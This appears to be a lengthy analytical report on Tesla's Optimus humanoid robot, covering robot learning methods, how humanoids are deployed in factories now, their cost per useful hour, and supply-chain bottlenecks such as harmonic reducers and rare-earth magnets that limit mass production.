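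The robots would train there by reinforcement learning. A robot attempts a task, the system scores the result, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. Elluswamy expected the robots to learn from failures as well as successes and eventually to do some tasks better than people. Unlike imitation, this method lets a robot find out what to do after its own mistakes and provides a record of what its motors and sensors did at the time.

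Somebody has to define what counts as a successful attempt. Musk called the practice "self-play", a term associated with programs that mastered Go by playing against themselves. Go has exact rules and a certain winner, whereas success in a physical task can be harder to measure. A camera may be enough to check whether a bolt is in a tray, but checking whether a connector is fully seated will be harder. A person or another robot also has to put the parts back after every attempt.

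Simulation avoids some of this work. A computer can run millions of simulated robots at once, reset them instantly and score them perfectly, because it tracks the position of every object. But the simulated physics is approximate, especially where soft fingers meet hard objects. This is one cause of the sim-to-real gap. For example, if simulated surfaces have slightly more grip than real ones, a policy may come to depend on that extra grip and then drop things in a factory.

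One way to narrow the gap is to vary friction, weight and motor strength at random in simulation, so that the real values fall within the range the policy was trained on. OpenAI used this method in 2019 to train a robot hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's Cube. The policy practised for the equivalent of about 13,000 years in simulation. Using a cube with built-in sensors that tracked the positions of its faces, the hand succeeded in 60 per cent of trials with moderate scrambles and 20 per cent with the hardest ones. The simulated skill transferred to a real hand, but learning to handle one object took an enormous amount of practice and the result was unreliable.

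Musk's plan adds far more real practice. Tens of thousands of physical robots would show where the simulation is wrong, and Tesla could correct it. If 10,000 robots practised for 20 hours a day, they would gain 73 million hours of experience a year. That is about 2 per cent of the figure for the cars, but very large for robotics. The robotics company Generalist reported in November 2025 that it had 270,000 hours of data on handling objects. The Academy could match that in less than two days.

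The Academy also looks affordable. At $30,000 each, the price in Binder's example, 10,000 robots would cost $300 million, about 1.5 per cent of the roughly $20 billion that Tesla expected to invest in 2026, according to Huxiu. The first robots will probably cost more than $30,000 each, though.

The unfinished hand is a more serious problem. If hands lasted only a month, 10,000 two-handed robots would wear out 240,000 hands a year. Every time Tesla changed the fingers, gears or sensors, some of the data collected with the old hand would become less useful. Tesla needs many robots to develop good software, but it has reason to wait until the hand's design is stable before building them.

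### A faster chip

Tesla intends to give Optimus a new chip, AI5, with about ten times the computing power of its current one, AI4. In July Musk said AI5 would go into Optimus first, with volume production around the middle of 2027. In October the target for putting it in the robot was around April 2027, and in December he expected volume production in the second quarter of 2027.

The policy that controls a robot's fingers has to run inside the robot, within the limits of its battery and cooling, because a distant data centre would respond too slowly. If a reply takes a fifth of a second, a slipping cup may already have fallen. Ten times the computing power would let Tesla run a larger network, or run the same network more often, if the chip's memory is fast enough.

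The chip may not be the main constraint. Musk said in December that Tesla's software for AI4 had become about ten times as efficient since early 2025 and had still not reached the hardware's limit, according to Cailian Press. Lambert reported that the design of the robot's AI was still unfinished in October. More computing power would help Tesla use its data, but a network would still need information about how hard to press.

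### Can robots learn dexterity by watching?

Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory and a cofounder of iRobot, maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks the industry is collecting the wrong data. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he criticised Tesla and Figure, another American humanoid maker, for expecting robots to learn dexterity from videos of people at work.

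Brooks's first reason is the importance of touch. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light mechanical contact, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. He described an experiment by the physiologist Roland Johansson in which a person picked up a match and lit it. When her fingertips were numbed, she took roughly four times as long, even though she could still see the match and move her muscles normally.

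The second reason comes from the history of machine learning. Brooks argued that networks succeeded with speech, images and text partly because engineers had already spent decades learning how to capture and encode them. Digital audio, for instance, keeps the parts of a sound that people can hear. Nobody has a comparable tradition of recording touch, so a company cannot simply collect vast amounts of touch data and train a network on it. Brooks claimed that training robots on video without touch data will not make them dexterous, though he did not argue that they can never be.

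The argument is strongest against the first stage of Tesla's plan, because videos from factories and the internet don't record force, and collecting more of them wouldn't change that. It is weaker against the Academy, where robots could record pressure at their fingertips while they practise, if their fingers have good sensors that survive the work. It also applies to Mowshowitz's suggestion that a sufficiently capable AI could steer a robot remotely. Such an AI might have an exact plan and still be unable to detect that a screw had begun to slip.

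There is good evidence that useful handling doesn't always require touch. People often operate robots with simple grippers by remote control, and they can fold clothes or pack boxes using cameras alone, so the images must contain enough information for those tasks. It is still unclear how much factory work can be done this way and how much is more like lighting the match.

### What robot foundation models can do

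A robot foundation model is a large neural network that engineers train on many tasks, and often on several types of robot, before adapting it to a particular job. In the best results, robots handle objects much more reliably than they did a few years ago, but most of these results come from machines simpler than Optimus.

In November 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence published a model, π*0.6, that controlled a pair of arms with two-jaw grippers. The model learned first from demonstrations, then from its own attempts. People took over when it was about to fail, and a second network learned to estimate how close the robot was to success at each moment. The company then trained the model to favour actions that improved this estimate. On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the number completed per hour and roughly halved the failures. The robot made espresso drinks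 for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a home new to it for more than two hours without interruption.

This is useful evidence for the Academy, because robots improved through real practice with far fewer than 10,000 machines. It is weaker evidence about hands, because a gripper has one degree of freedom and the model did not have to coordinate fingers.

Generalist reported higher success rates in April 2026. Its GEN-1 model averaged 99 per cent on a set of simple tasks, compared with 64 per cent for its predecessors, after about one hour of robot data for each task. Most of the model's earlier training used recordings from devices that people wore while handling objects. That supports Tesla's view that robots can learn much of what they need from human data, but these devices capture hand movements more directly than ordinary video can.

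A 99 per cent success rate would still be troublesome in a factory. A robot that performed a one-minute task for 6,000 hours a year would make 360,000 attempts and fail 3,600 times, or about ten times a day. The disruption caused by each failure matters as much as the failure rate. The failures might have little effect if the robot could correct most of them itself, but if each one stopped the line, the factory would soon stop using the robot.

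Figure came closer to the problem Tesla has set itself. In January 2026 it showed a humanoid unloading and reloading a dishwasher over four minutes, with a model called Helix 02 controlling its whole body. The robot walked around a kitchen and carried out 61 separate actions without help. In other videos it unscrewed a bottle cap, picked a pill out of a box and pushed a measured amount of liquid from a syringe. Its hands had cameras in the palms and touch sensors in the fingertips. Brooks had named Figure among the companies neglecting touch. Its use of these sensors supports his view that dexterity needs touch, though the results count against his pessimism. The videos do not show how often the robot succeeds.

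They also show that Musk's description of his competitors was too sweeping. On the July call he said that the impressive robot demonstrations online were pre-programmed or remote-controlled, and that no humanoid could do generalised tasks. The second claim is easier to defend, because a robot that can empty a dishwasher may be useless at wiring a car door. Musk set the same standard for Optimus. He wants it to perform a new task after hearing a request or watching a video.

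Hu noted in October that Tesla had seldom shown Optimus handling objects since the first prototype. Musk promised then that within a month or two he would release a video of the robot doing things nobody had programmed. A video could show that Optimus has learned a skill, but judging its value in a factory would also require knowing how many attempts the robot made, how many failed and how long the hands lasted.

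## What work do humanoid robots do in factories now?

Most humanoids at work in factories and warehouses pick up parts or boxes in one place and put them down in another. Alex Zhou, founder of the robot-hand maker LinkerBot, estimated in October 2026 that companies had installed about 20,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) reports that only a few thousand were really working and that customers had bought most of the rest for entertainment.

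### Figure at BMW

The most detailed record of a humanoid working on a car line comes from BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, which tried Figure AI's second robot, Figure 02, in 2025. The robot took three sheet-metal parts from racks and placed them to within 5 millimetres on a welding fixture, a frame that holds them in place. Conventional robot arms then welded them. Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports more than 1,250 hours of running time, 90,000 parts loaded and 30,000 cars that the work contributed to. Two robots did this work, according to Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025).

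Figure's early publicity overstated its robots' work at BMW. In February 2025 its chief executive, Brett Adcock, spoke of a "fleet" of robots there. A BMW spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that until some time in March, a Figure robot had only practiced at the plant outside production hours.

The job required a full cycle every 84 seconds. The robot loaded 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours. At three parts per car, that is 30,000 cycles, or one every 150 seconds, which is 56 per cent of the required pace. Some of those hours may have been spent waiting for the line, so the robot may have been quicker. Figure also aimed to load more than 99 per cent of cycles correctly in each shift and to need no human intervention, but it published neither result. A ten-hour shift at the required pace has about 430 cycles, so a robot could load four of them wrongly and still meet the first target. The forearm failed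 most often. It has to fit three degrees of freedom and their electronics into a small space without overheating.

In June 2026, BMW announced a harder job for the next model, Figure 03 (BMW Group, 2026). Parts arrive unsorted in large containers, and the robot places them on a trolley in the order in which workers will fit them. It runs for four to five hours on a charge, after which a second robot can take over, according to Automotive Logistics' *Figuring out humanoid logistics at Spartanburg*. BMW was still validating the application and would not say how many robots it aimed to use. It also did not disclose how many robots there were or how fast they worked, according to Humanoid.guide's *BMW deploys Figure 03 humanoid for Spartanburg logistics*. In August, Ulrich Wieland, who runs logistics at the plant, said "they're still slower than humans", according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking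 Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026).

### Digit in warehouses

Agility Robotics, an Oregon company, has the longest commercial record. At a warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, its two-legged robot Digit lifts plastic boxes, or totes, off mobile robots and puts them on conveyors. GXO, the logistics company that runs the site, began a pilot in late 2023 and signed a multi-year contract in June 2024. Digit has since moved more than 100,000 totes there, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026).

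Agility announced in November 2025 that its robots had moved their 100,000th tote at GXO's site, about 17 months after GXO signed the contract. That averages roughly 270 totes per weekday for the whole site, which a person moving one every 20 seconds would finish in an hour and a half. The average includes the start-up period, and neither company has published how many hours the robots worked. Agility lists three robots at GXO and reports about 98 per cent accuracy "while on-task", a figure that does not measure how often they stop.

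Numbers elsewhere are similar. Schaeffler, a German bearing maker, says it has three Digits in its American plants, though Agility counts eight. According to New Market Pitch's *Agility Digit Deployment Tracker (2026)* (2026), Digit has worked eight-hour daily shifts at Schaeffler's plant in Cheraw, South Carolina, since early 2025, and about 75 Digits are in use worldwide. Toyota's Canadian subsidiary has contracted for seven and was deploying three of them in April.

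Crowe (2026), in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*, reported that Agility had 65,000 operating hours across nine customer sites, sales of $1.8 million in 2025 and an operating loss of $140 million. Sales for the first half of 2026 were $174,362, less than the price of one robot. According to Nexithon Technologies, GXO's chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, said the company had not yet made a return on its humanoids and expected one in a couple of years. GXO, the customer with the most experience, is betting that later robots will be much better than the ones it has. It is taking Digit to two more warehouses in 2027, and in November it signed a letter of intent for up to 1,000 Apollo robots from Apptronik, a Texan company.

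### Chinese car plants and Hyundai

UBTech, a robot maker in Shenzhen, has placed its Walker S humanoids with several Chinese carmakers, including BYD, Nio and Zeekr, where they sort parts, carry boxes and inspect finished work. Michael Tam, UBTech's chief brand officer, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the latest model, Walker S2, was 30 to 50 per cent as productive as a person, and only in certain jobs, such as stacking boxes and checking quality. The company hoped to reach 80 per cent by 2027.

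Robots in China have done better at very narrow jobs. Nexithon Technologies reported that PIABOT's G2 completed 2,283 tasks without an error in an eight-hour trial, or one every 12.6 seconds, and cut the cycle time for a seat-belt component from 18 seconds to 12.9. But a single shift is too short to test durability, and engineers have long been able to automate short, repetitive jobs like these with ordinary machines.

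Boston Dynamics, which Hyundai owns, unveiled the production version of its Atlas humanoid in January 2026. AlgeriaTech News reported that all the Atlas robots to be built that year were committed to a Hyundai application centre and Google DeepMind. Atlas had sorted roof racks without help in a test at Hyundai's plant near Savannah, Georgia, but Hyundai does not plan to have it regularly sort parts there until 2028, or assemble components until 2030. Hyundai has good reason to move quickly, as one of the world's largest carmakers and the owner of its robot supplier, so its schedule implies that assembly work is still years away.

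### What Optimus has done at Tesla

In June 2024 Tesla announced that two Optimus robots were performing tasks autonomously in one of its factories. Musk admitted in January 2026 that no Optimus robots were doing "useful work" in Tesla's factories, according to Electrek's *Tesla pushes Optimus V3 reveal later this year* (2026).

By late summer Tesla was building several hundred robots a week and keeping them. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*, relayed a report by The Information that Tesla used most of them for testing, training and data collection. A few worked in Tesla's factories under supervision, in tightly controlled areas, on specific tasks that engineers had programmed them to do. This is an advance on January, but far short of the 10 to 20 per cent of a Gigafactory's work that Musk had guessed version 3 could do.

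### Have humanoids built humanoids?

Figure made the most specific promise in March 2025, when it introduced its California factory and said its humanoids would help build other humanoids there, adding that "this will take place this year". Figure AI's *BotQ* describes the robots assembling key components and carrying goods between stations so that the factory needs no conveyors. In 2026, Automotive Logistics still wrote that Figure would use humanoids on that line "this year".

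The factory has sped up a great deal, and by April 2026 it could make one robot an hour on a line with more than 150 networked workstations. Figure AI's *Ramping Figure 03 Production* attributes the increase to better parts from suppliers, more than 50 inspection points and purpose-built software, and mentions no humanoids at the workstations. The finished robots went to research, data collection, housework trials and the development of commercial uses.

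Carrying parts would contribute little to closure, the share of the work that robots can do for themselves. Suppose one person staffs each of the 150 workstations and ten more carry parts. If the factory makes one robot an hour, each robot takes 160 hours of labour there. If humanoids replaced all ten carriers, they would do 6 per cent of the work, and output per worker would rise by 7 per cent. To double output per worker, they would also have to staff 70 of the workstations. Counting the labour at suppliers would make both gains smaller.

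Apptronik made a similar promise in February 2025, when the contract manufacturer Jabil agreed to produce its Apollo robots. Jabil would also test new Apollos in its own plants, on jobs such as inspection, sorting, delivering parts to the line and simple sub-assembly. Apptronik presented this as a step towards Apollo robots building more Apollos. But Jabil makes thousands of other products, so an Apollo at a Jabil plant might never handle a robot part. The best-documented Chinese projects are also outside robot manufacturing, in industries such as cars, clothing and components.

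As of early December 2026, no maker appears to have published evidence that humanoids do a substantial share of humanoid assembly. A video of a humanoid tightening a bolt on another would not be enough to show this, but a count of the labour hours that people and humanoids each put into one finished robot would be convincing.

The count would also have to treat teleoperation as human labour. If a person steers the robot from another room, an hour of its work still uses an hour of somebody's time. Demonstrations have often left unclear how much the robots do on their own. At a Tesla party in October 2024, Optimus robots served drinks and chatted with guests, but people remotely controlled much of what they did. 1X, a Californian company, sells a household humanoid called Neo and openly offers remote operators for chores the robot has not yet learned. If one operator helps 20 robots for a few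 minutes each, the robots do most of the work themselves. But the companies running factory trials have seldom published how often people step in.

### The robots that factories already have

Robots without legs have built robots for decades. Fanuc, a Japanese maker of industrial arms, has used its own arms to make more of them since at least the early 2000s, and parts of its factory can run for weeks without people. This did not lead to explosive economic growth. People still maintained the machines, other companies still supplied many of the parts, and Fanuc could sell only as many arms as its customers had a use for. Musk's claim therefore depends on humanoids doing the work that people still do alongside Fanuc's arms.

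Factories already use those arms widely. The International Federation of Robotics counted more than 4.6 million industrial robots in use in 2024, over 200 times the number of humanoids that Zhou thought companies installed in 2025. A typical arm returns to the same point to within a tenth of a millimetre, runs on mains power and works for years. In a car plant, arms do nearly all the welding and painting. But each part has to arrive in a known position, and engineers have to design a station around the arms, often with a fence. BMW's line shows the usual division of labour, with a person (or for a few months a Figure 02) putting loose metal on the fixture and arms doing everything after that.

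Tesla ran into a limit of this kind of automation in 2018, while it was struggling to build the Model 3. A machine meant to pick up fluffy fibreglass mats and lay them on battery packs did the job badly. "Humans are underrated," Musk wrote that spring. Tesla later tested the mats, found that they did nothing, and stopped fitting them.

Redesign can also save more labour than a robot can. Figure AI used to cut some of its parts from solid metal, which could take more than a week. It now moulds them in under 20 seconds. The company already uses ordinary automation to grease gearboxes and test battery cells, and it considers the cell-testing machine far faster than a person. Neither the moulds nor these machines require a humanoid. In the earlier model, moulds reduce L, the hours of labour in each robot, and dedicated machines can raise c, the share of that labour that people do not have to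 do.

### Does a factory robot need legs?

The argument for giving robots a human shape is that they could do the factory work that is not yet automated. Companies have built their plants for people, with aisles, shelves, trolleys and hand tools, and a robot of the same size and reach can take over a job without anybody rebuilding the station. A machine built only to load sheet metal is worthless when the car model changes, whereas a humanoid could in principle be sorting parts the next week. Figure's robots at BMW have moved from loading to sequencing, though with a new generation of hardware and a year of development in between. A single design that suits many jobs can also sell in large numbers, which makes each robot cheaper.

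Ben Armstrong, who directs MIT's Industrial Performance Center, told the New York Times that a humanoid can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem". Many repetitive jobs need only a chute, a simple arm or a better trolley, and car factories have already automated much of the easy work. Sterling Anderson, General Motors' product chief, agrees that hands are useful in a factory but says "it's not clear that legs are", according to Carscoops. GM is testing robotic arms and hands without legs.

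I think the objection to legs is stronger than the objection to hands.

On flat factory floors, wheels are cheaper and steadier than legs and use less battery power. Robotics & Automation News (2026) reported that BMW's plant in Leipzig is testing AEON, a robot with a human-like upper body that moves on wheels. Legs also make a robot harder to stop safely. An ordinary robot arm stops when somebody cuts its power, but a walking robot falls over and may land on someone nearby. Agility is designing the next version of its Digit robot to work alongside people, according to GeekWire. Legs are more useful on stairs, in narrow aisles and in homes, so a company has more reason to use them if it wants one robot for every market than if it only wants to run a factory.

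### What a useful hour costs

Suppose a robot costs P to buy and install, lasts T years, needs M a year in upkeep and runs for H hours a year. Let s be its output compared with a person's in the same time, after all stoppages. Then

cost per useful hour = (P/T + M)/(H × s)

Agility's published prices let a customer buy the forthcoming Digit v5 for about $200,000, plus $20,000 for deployment and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance, or rent it for $8,500 a month plus a $25,000 deployment fee. If the robot lasts five years, as Agility assumes, the total cost averages $80,000 a year to buy and $107,000 a year to rent.

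| Hours run per year | Bought, human speed | Bought, half speed | Rented, human speed | Rented, half speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (one shift) | $40 | $80 | $54 | $107 |
| 4,000 (two shifts) | $20 | $40 | $27 | $54 |
| 6,000 (three shifts) | $13 | $27 | $18 | $36 |

Sankar (2026), in *Agility Robotics*, calculates from official wage data that the median American warehouse labourer earns $18.38 an hour and costs an employer about $24 to $28. Production workers in American factories earn about $30 an hour on average, and the same mark-up puts their cost at $39 to $46. A rented Digit working at human speed therefore matches a warehouse labourer on cost only if it runs two shifts a day, as Sankar also concludes. At half human speed, the top of UBTech's range, a bought Digit on two shifts costs about as much as a factory worker and considerably more than a warehouse labourer.

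These figures understate the robot's cost because they leave out supervision. If a worker who costs $26 an hour looks after five robots, that adds about $5 to each hour a robot runs, or $10 to each useful hour at half speed. The figures also assume that the robot lasts five years, but no Digit v5 is that old yet, and Figure retired its whole Figure 02 fleet when the next model came out. If a bought Digit lasted only two years, a useful hour on two shifts at half speed would cost $73 instead of $40.

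The price could fall a long way. Agility estimates that the parts for one Digit cost about $150,000 now, and it aims to cut that to $30,000 once it makes 10,000 a year. It spends about $15,000 to install each robot and another $15,000 a year to service it. If Agility met its target, parts, installation and servicing would come to $24,000 a year, or $12 per useful hour for a robot working two shifts at half speed. That excludes assembly, overheads and profit. At that cost, even a slow robot would interest factories. Servicing would make up more than 60 per cent of the $12, so halving the service bill would save $3.75 an hour, while halving the cost of the parts again would save only $1.50.

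## What would it take to build a million humanoids a year in America?

A million robots a year is about 19,000 a week, or one every 32 seconds, day and night. A car assembly line usually turns out about one car a minute. *Market Outlook for Precision Gearboxes and Geared Motors* (Mou, 2026) puts worldwide humanoid production at just under 2,000 robots in 2024 and more than 10,000 in 2025. Tesla would have to make about 100 times the 2025 total, or 50 times if Zhou's higher figure of 20,000 is right.

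Final assembly is probably not the hardest part. Figure's California factory makes one robot an hour with about 150 workstations. Making a million a year would take 114 such factories running nonstop and, with one person at each workstation, about 83,000 full-time workers. Tesla wants a much faster line for the Cybercab, its two-seat driverless taxi, that would finish one every 10 seconds and eventually every 5, Cailian Press reported. At one robot every 10 seconds, a line running nonstop could assemble more than three million a year if it had enough parts.

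### The scarcest part sets the pace

Optimus has about 10,000 parts, and Musk told investors in October that output would depend on the weakest link in the supply chain, according to Huxiu. If each robot needs nᵢ of part i, and factories can supply Sᵢ of that part a year, then

robots per year = the smallest value of Sᵢ/nᵢ

For example, suppose each robot needs 14 of a particular gear, and Tesla has five million of those gears and enough of every other part for a million robots. It could finish only about 357,000 robots, and doubling the supply of the other parts would not increase that number.

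*Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*, published by the consulting firm McKinsey in April 2026, rates how likely each kind of part is to delay the industry. The table lists these ratings alongside the quantities needed for a million Optimus robots.

| Part | For one robot | For a million robots | Bottleneck risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic reducers | 14 | 14 million | High |
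| Roller screws | Up to 14 | Up to 14 million | High |
| Hand actuators | 50 to 100 | 50 to 100 million | Not rated separately |
| Rare-earth magnets | 2 to 4 kg | 2,000 to 4,000 tonnes | High |
| Battery cells | 2.3 kWh | 2.3 GWh | Low |
| AI computer | 1 | 1 million | High for most makers |

Two of the rows are uncertain. McKinsey counts 50 actuators in the two hands together, but Musk told an investment conference in November 2025 that there were 50 in each hand and forearm, "so that's 100 per robot", according to a transcript in The Singju Post. Tesla has not published the weight of the magnets, so the figure in the table is a rough assumption.

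### Fourteen million harmonic reducers

A harmonic reducer fits a high gear ratio into the small space of a robot's joint. Inside it, an oval plug stretches a thin steel cup into an oval. The cup has teeth around its outside and sits in a rigid ring with teeth on the inside, but the two sets of teeth mesh only at the ends of the oval. As the motor turns the plug, the places where they mesh travel around the ring. The ring usually has two more teeth than the cup, so each turn of the motor leaves the cup two teeth behind. If the cup has C teeth and the ring has R,

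reduction ratio = C/(R − C)

With 200 and 202 teeth, the motor turns 100 times for each turn of the joint.

The cup is the hard part to make. It bends twice with every turn of the motor, or 4,000 times a minute at 2,000 turns a minute, so a tiny flaw in the steel can grow into a crack. Manufacturers have to shape a very thin wall, harden it without warping it, and cut the teeth to within a few microns. The process has about 13 steps, according to *China's Unitree Will Dominate Global Robotics* (Knuhtsen, Ciminelli and Rintamaki, 2026). McKinsey adds that producers need special tooling and measuring equipment, and that customers take a long time to approve a new supplier.

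According to Ke Leixi and the business news service Yicai, Musk said at Tesla's shareholders' meeting on 3 December 2026 that a million robots would need about 14 million harmonic reducers, roughly six times the world's output. Fourteen per robot fits the usual description of Optimus, in which 14 of the 28 actuators turn a joint and the other 14 push or pull.

Musk's figures imply that the world makes about 2.3 million harmonic drives a year. MarketPublishers' *Global Harmonic Drive Market Research Report 2026* (2026) puts 2024 production at about 2.0 million, at an average price of $234. Tesla would need seven times that many, or six times the world's output if production has grown by 17 per cent since 2024. Musk's claim is therefore roughly right.

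It also means that Tesla could not reach a million by outbidding everyone else. If it bought every harmonic reducer in the world, it could build only about 143,000 robots at 14 reducers each, and makers of industrial arms would get none. Epoch AI's estimate is much higher, at half a million humanoids a year. At 14 each, those robots would need seven million reducers, so the estimate must assume fewer reducers per robot, a wider range of gears or a larger supply.

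Global Info Research (2026) estimated that manufacturers made only 58,790 harmonic reducers for humanoids in 2024, enough for about 4,200 Optimus robots. It expects sales to grow about 120-fold, from $20 million in 2025 to $2.49 billion in 2032. At the 2024 price of $246 each, $2.49 billion would buy about 10 million reducers, which is fewer than Tesla alone wants. Prices will probably fall, so the same amount would buy more.

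Japan's Harmonic Drive Systems leads in the technology, according to MarketPublishers' *Global Harmonic Drive Precision Gear Reducer for Industrial Robots Market Research Report* (2026), which also mentions producers in the United States, Canada and South Korea. Many Chinese companies have entered the business. The largest, Leaderdrive, has 30 to 40 per cent of the Chinese market, according to a J.P. Morgan estimate in Humanoid.guide's *Leaderdrive harmonic reducers surge as humanoid demand lifts shares*. Han's Motion of Shenzhen, a promising newcomer, sold 98,080 reducers in 2022. To build a million humanoids a year, Tesla would need about 143 suppliers of that size. American companies know how to make harmonic reducers, but they have far less capacity than that would require.

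Tesla's answer is to make them itself. If the tenfold efficiency that Musk claims for some of its gear-cutting methods means that a machine can cut ten times as many gears, Tesla would need only about 70 per cent as much cutting equipment as the whole industry used in 2024. That would make an otherwise impossible equipment purchase feasible, though the factory would still be large. But cutting is only one stage of making a reducer. If it takes 30 per cent of the machine time, cutting ten times as fast saves 27 per cent of the total, and the rest of the plant still has to be about five times the size of today's world industry.

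Tesla could also use fewer harmonic reducers. Unitree builds its joints with planetary gears, in which several small gears circle a central one. Knuhtsen and colleagues found that planetary gears cost up to 80 per cent less than harmonic reducers, waste less energy, and can be cut on standard machines in many workshops. But they reduce the motor's speed much less, usually by a factor of under 20. A joint with a ratio of 20 instead of 100 needs five times the turning force from its motor. In the same motor, this takes about five times the current and produces about 25 times the heat, because heat rises with the square of the current.

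Unitree fits larger motors to limit the problem, but early versions of its G1 humanoid could hold two kilograms at arm's length for only a few seconds before they had to cool down, though later motors run cooler. Musk wants Optimus to carry heavy objects for long periods, so Tesla has good reason to keep the expensive gears in the joints that bear the most weight. Even if it replaced half of those gears, it would still need seven million a year.

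### Screws, bearings and the gears in the hand

A roller screw converts a motor's rotation into a straight push, as a car jack does. The motor turns a threaded shaft, and small threaded rollers between the shaft and the surrounding nut carry the load. Because many threads share the force, a slim roller screw can lift a robot's whole leg. Manufacturers harden the shaft, nut and rollers, then grind the threads so accurately that all the rollers press equally.

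McKinsey considers roller screws an even more acute risk than harmonic reducers because they have always been a niche product with few makers, such as Sweden's SKF and some Asian specialists. American companies also make roller screws, mainly for industrial machinery and aircraft, but Morgan Stanley's *Humanoids* (2025) found few American alternatives for screws, reducers, motors or batteries.

Grinding takes time, and adding workers cannot shorten it much. If one complete screw takes an hour on a grinder, making 14 million a year would require about 2,300 grinders running 6,000 hours each. At $1 million apiece, they would cost $2.3 billion. Tesla can afford that, but someone has to build the grinders first, and the companies that make them are also used to small orders.

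Ordinary bearings are a much smaller worry. These rings of hardened steel balls or rollers let a joint turn freely, and large companies make them by the billion. The United States has real capacity to make them, including at Timken, an Ohio company, and at Schaeffler's plants in South Carolina. Factories also make large numbers of encoders, the sensors that measure a joint's angle, though not all are quick or steady enough for a walking machine. China still makes about 40 per cent of the precision bearings and encoders in humanoids, according to RoboHorizon's *The Real Humanoid Robot War Is Fought in the Supply Chain* (2026).

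The gears in the hands may be scarcer than the harmonic reducers. They are tiny, Tesla designed them itself, and no world market exists for them. If each of a robot's 50 to 100 small actuators has two stages of planetary gears, with five gears per stage, a million robots a year would need 500 million to a billion small gears, or 16 to 32 every second. Factories that make watches, toys and power tools do produce small gears at such rates, often by moulding plastic or pressing metal powder. But those gears don't usually have to carry large loads for years with almost no play between the teeth. Tesla is also trying to scale up production of its hand gears while it may still change their design.

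### Magnets and the Chinese licences

Electric motors are among the easiest parts of a humanoid to get, although the magnets inside them are harder to get. A motor is mostly copper wire wound on thin sheets of steel, and magnets that turn when current flows through the wire. Carmakers and their suppliers make millions of motors a year, and Tesla makes its own for its cars.

A robot's motors need magnets of neodymium, iron and boron, the strongest kind in common use. Ferrite magnets are cheap and contain no rare earths, but they produce only about a third of the magnetic field, so a motor of the same size gives about a third of the turning force. A pump can make up the difference with a bigger motor, but a robot's shoulder has to lift the motors in the elbow and wrist, and if those are heavier, every joint above them needs a heavier motor too.

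Rare earths are 17 metals that occur together and are fairly plentiful. They are difficult to separate because they react almost identically. Refiners dissolve the ore in acid and pass the liquid through hundreds of tanks of solvent, each of which separates the metals a little further. Other plants turn the purified material into metal, melt it with iron and boron, grind the alloy to powder, press the powder in a magnetic field so that its grains line up, and bake it into a solid magnet.

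China has about 69 per cent of the world's rare-earth mining and 90 per cent of the capacity for refining and magnet processing, according to McKinsey. Musk told Patel and Collison that America mines rare-earth ore and sends it by train and ship to China, which refines it, makes it into magnets, puts the magnets into motors and ships the motors back. Part of that account was out of date by February 2026, because MP Materials, which runs the large rare-earth mine at Mountain Pass in California, had stopped sending its ore concentrate to China in 2025.

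In April 2025, during its trade dispute with the United States, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets that contain some of them. The two that matter most to robots are dysprosium and terbium, which manufacturers add in small amounts to neodymium magnets to keep them strong when a motor gets hot. Exporters had to show who would use the magnets and for what purpose. Later that month Musk told investors that the rules had affected Optimus because its arms used such magnets. Tesla was trying to get a licence, and Musk said China wanted an assurance that the magnets would not go into weapons.

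At 2 to 4 kilograms of neodymium magnets per robot, a million robots would use 2,000 to 4,000 tonnes, only a percent or two of what the world makes in a year. Tesla's difficulty is that one government can hold up the supply. The magnets are a small fraction of a robot's cost, but Tesla cannot complete a robot without them.

American magnet production has restarted from almost nothing. MP Materials began making magnets in Fort Worth, Texas, in 2025, at a plant designed for about 1,000 tonnes a year. It planned to expand to about 3,000 tonnes and then open a second plant, raising its total to 10,000 tonnes a year from about 2028. The German company VAC opened another factory in South Carolina. On these plans, American magnets could supply a million robots a year before the end of the decade. But General Motors and Apple had already agreed to buy much of MP's early output, and the heavier metals,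 dysprosium and terbium, still came almost entirely from Chinese refineries in 2025.

Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley* cites the bank's estimate that new rare-earth capacity can take up to 20 years to build. That is reasonable for new mines but too pessimistic for magnet factories. MP started building its Texas plant in 2022 and was producing magnets there three years later.

America probably lacks rare-earth refineries mainly because low Chinese prices make private investors wary and few people understand the chemistry. Musk partly blamed the country's lack of refineries on a shortage of labour ("you just run out of humans"), but MP ran its mine, refinery and new magnet plant with fewer than a thousand employees at the end of 2024. Robots could help build the plants, but they would first need to be able to weld pipes and pour concrete.

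### Batteries, chips and touch sensors

The previous version of Optimus carried a 2.3-kilowatt-hour battery worth about $300, according to Live in the Future's *Tesla Needs 43 Optimus Robots to Match One Model S Battery*. A million such batteries would hold 2.3 gigawatt-hours. Tesla installed 13.5 gigawatt-hours of stationary storage in the second quarter of 2026, according to its July earnings call, so the robots would need as much battery capacity as it installed in about 16 days. China dominates battery cell production, but Tesla has started refining lithium and cathode materials in Texas and is expanding its own cell production. However, its finance chief warned in July that batteries were limiting growth in its car output. If batteries remain scarce, making one fewer car would free enough for about 30 robots.

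A million AI chips a year would not be extraordinary either. Tesla delivered 486,500 cars in the third quarter of 2026, each with a computer similar to the one in Optimus. At that rate, a million robots a year would increase the number of computers it needs by roughly half. Tesla arranged for Samsung and TSMC, the largest contract chipmakers, to produce its new AI5 chip at their American plants. The chip risk that McKinsey describes is also less serious for Tesla than for its rivals, because Tesla adapted a system it already had, while most of them have to combine computers, motor controllers and safety systems from several suppliers.

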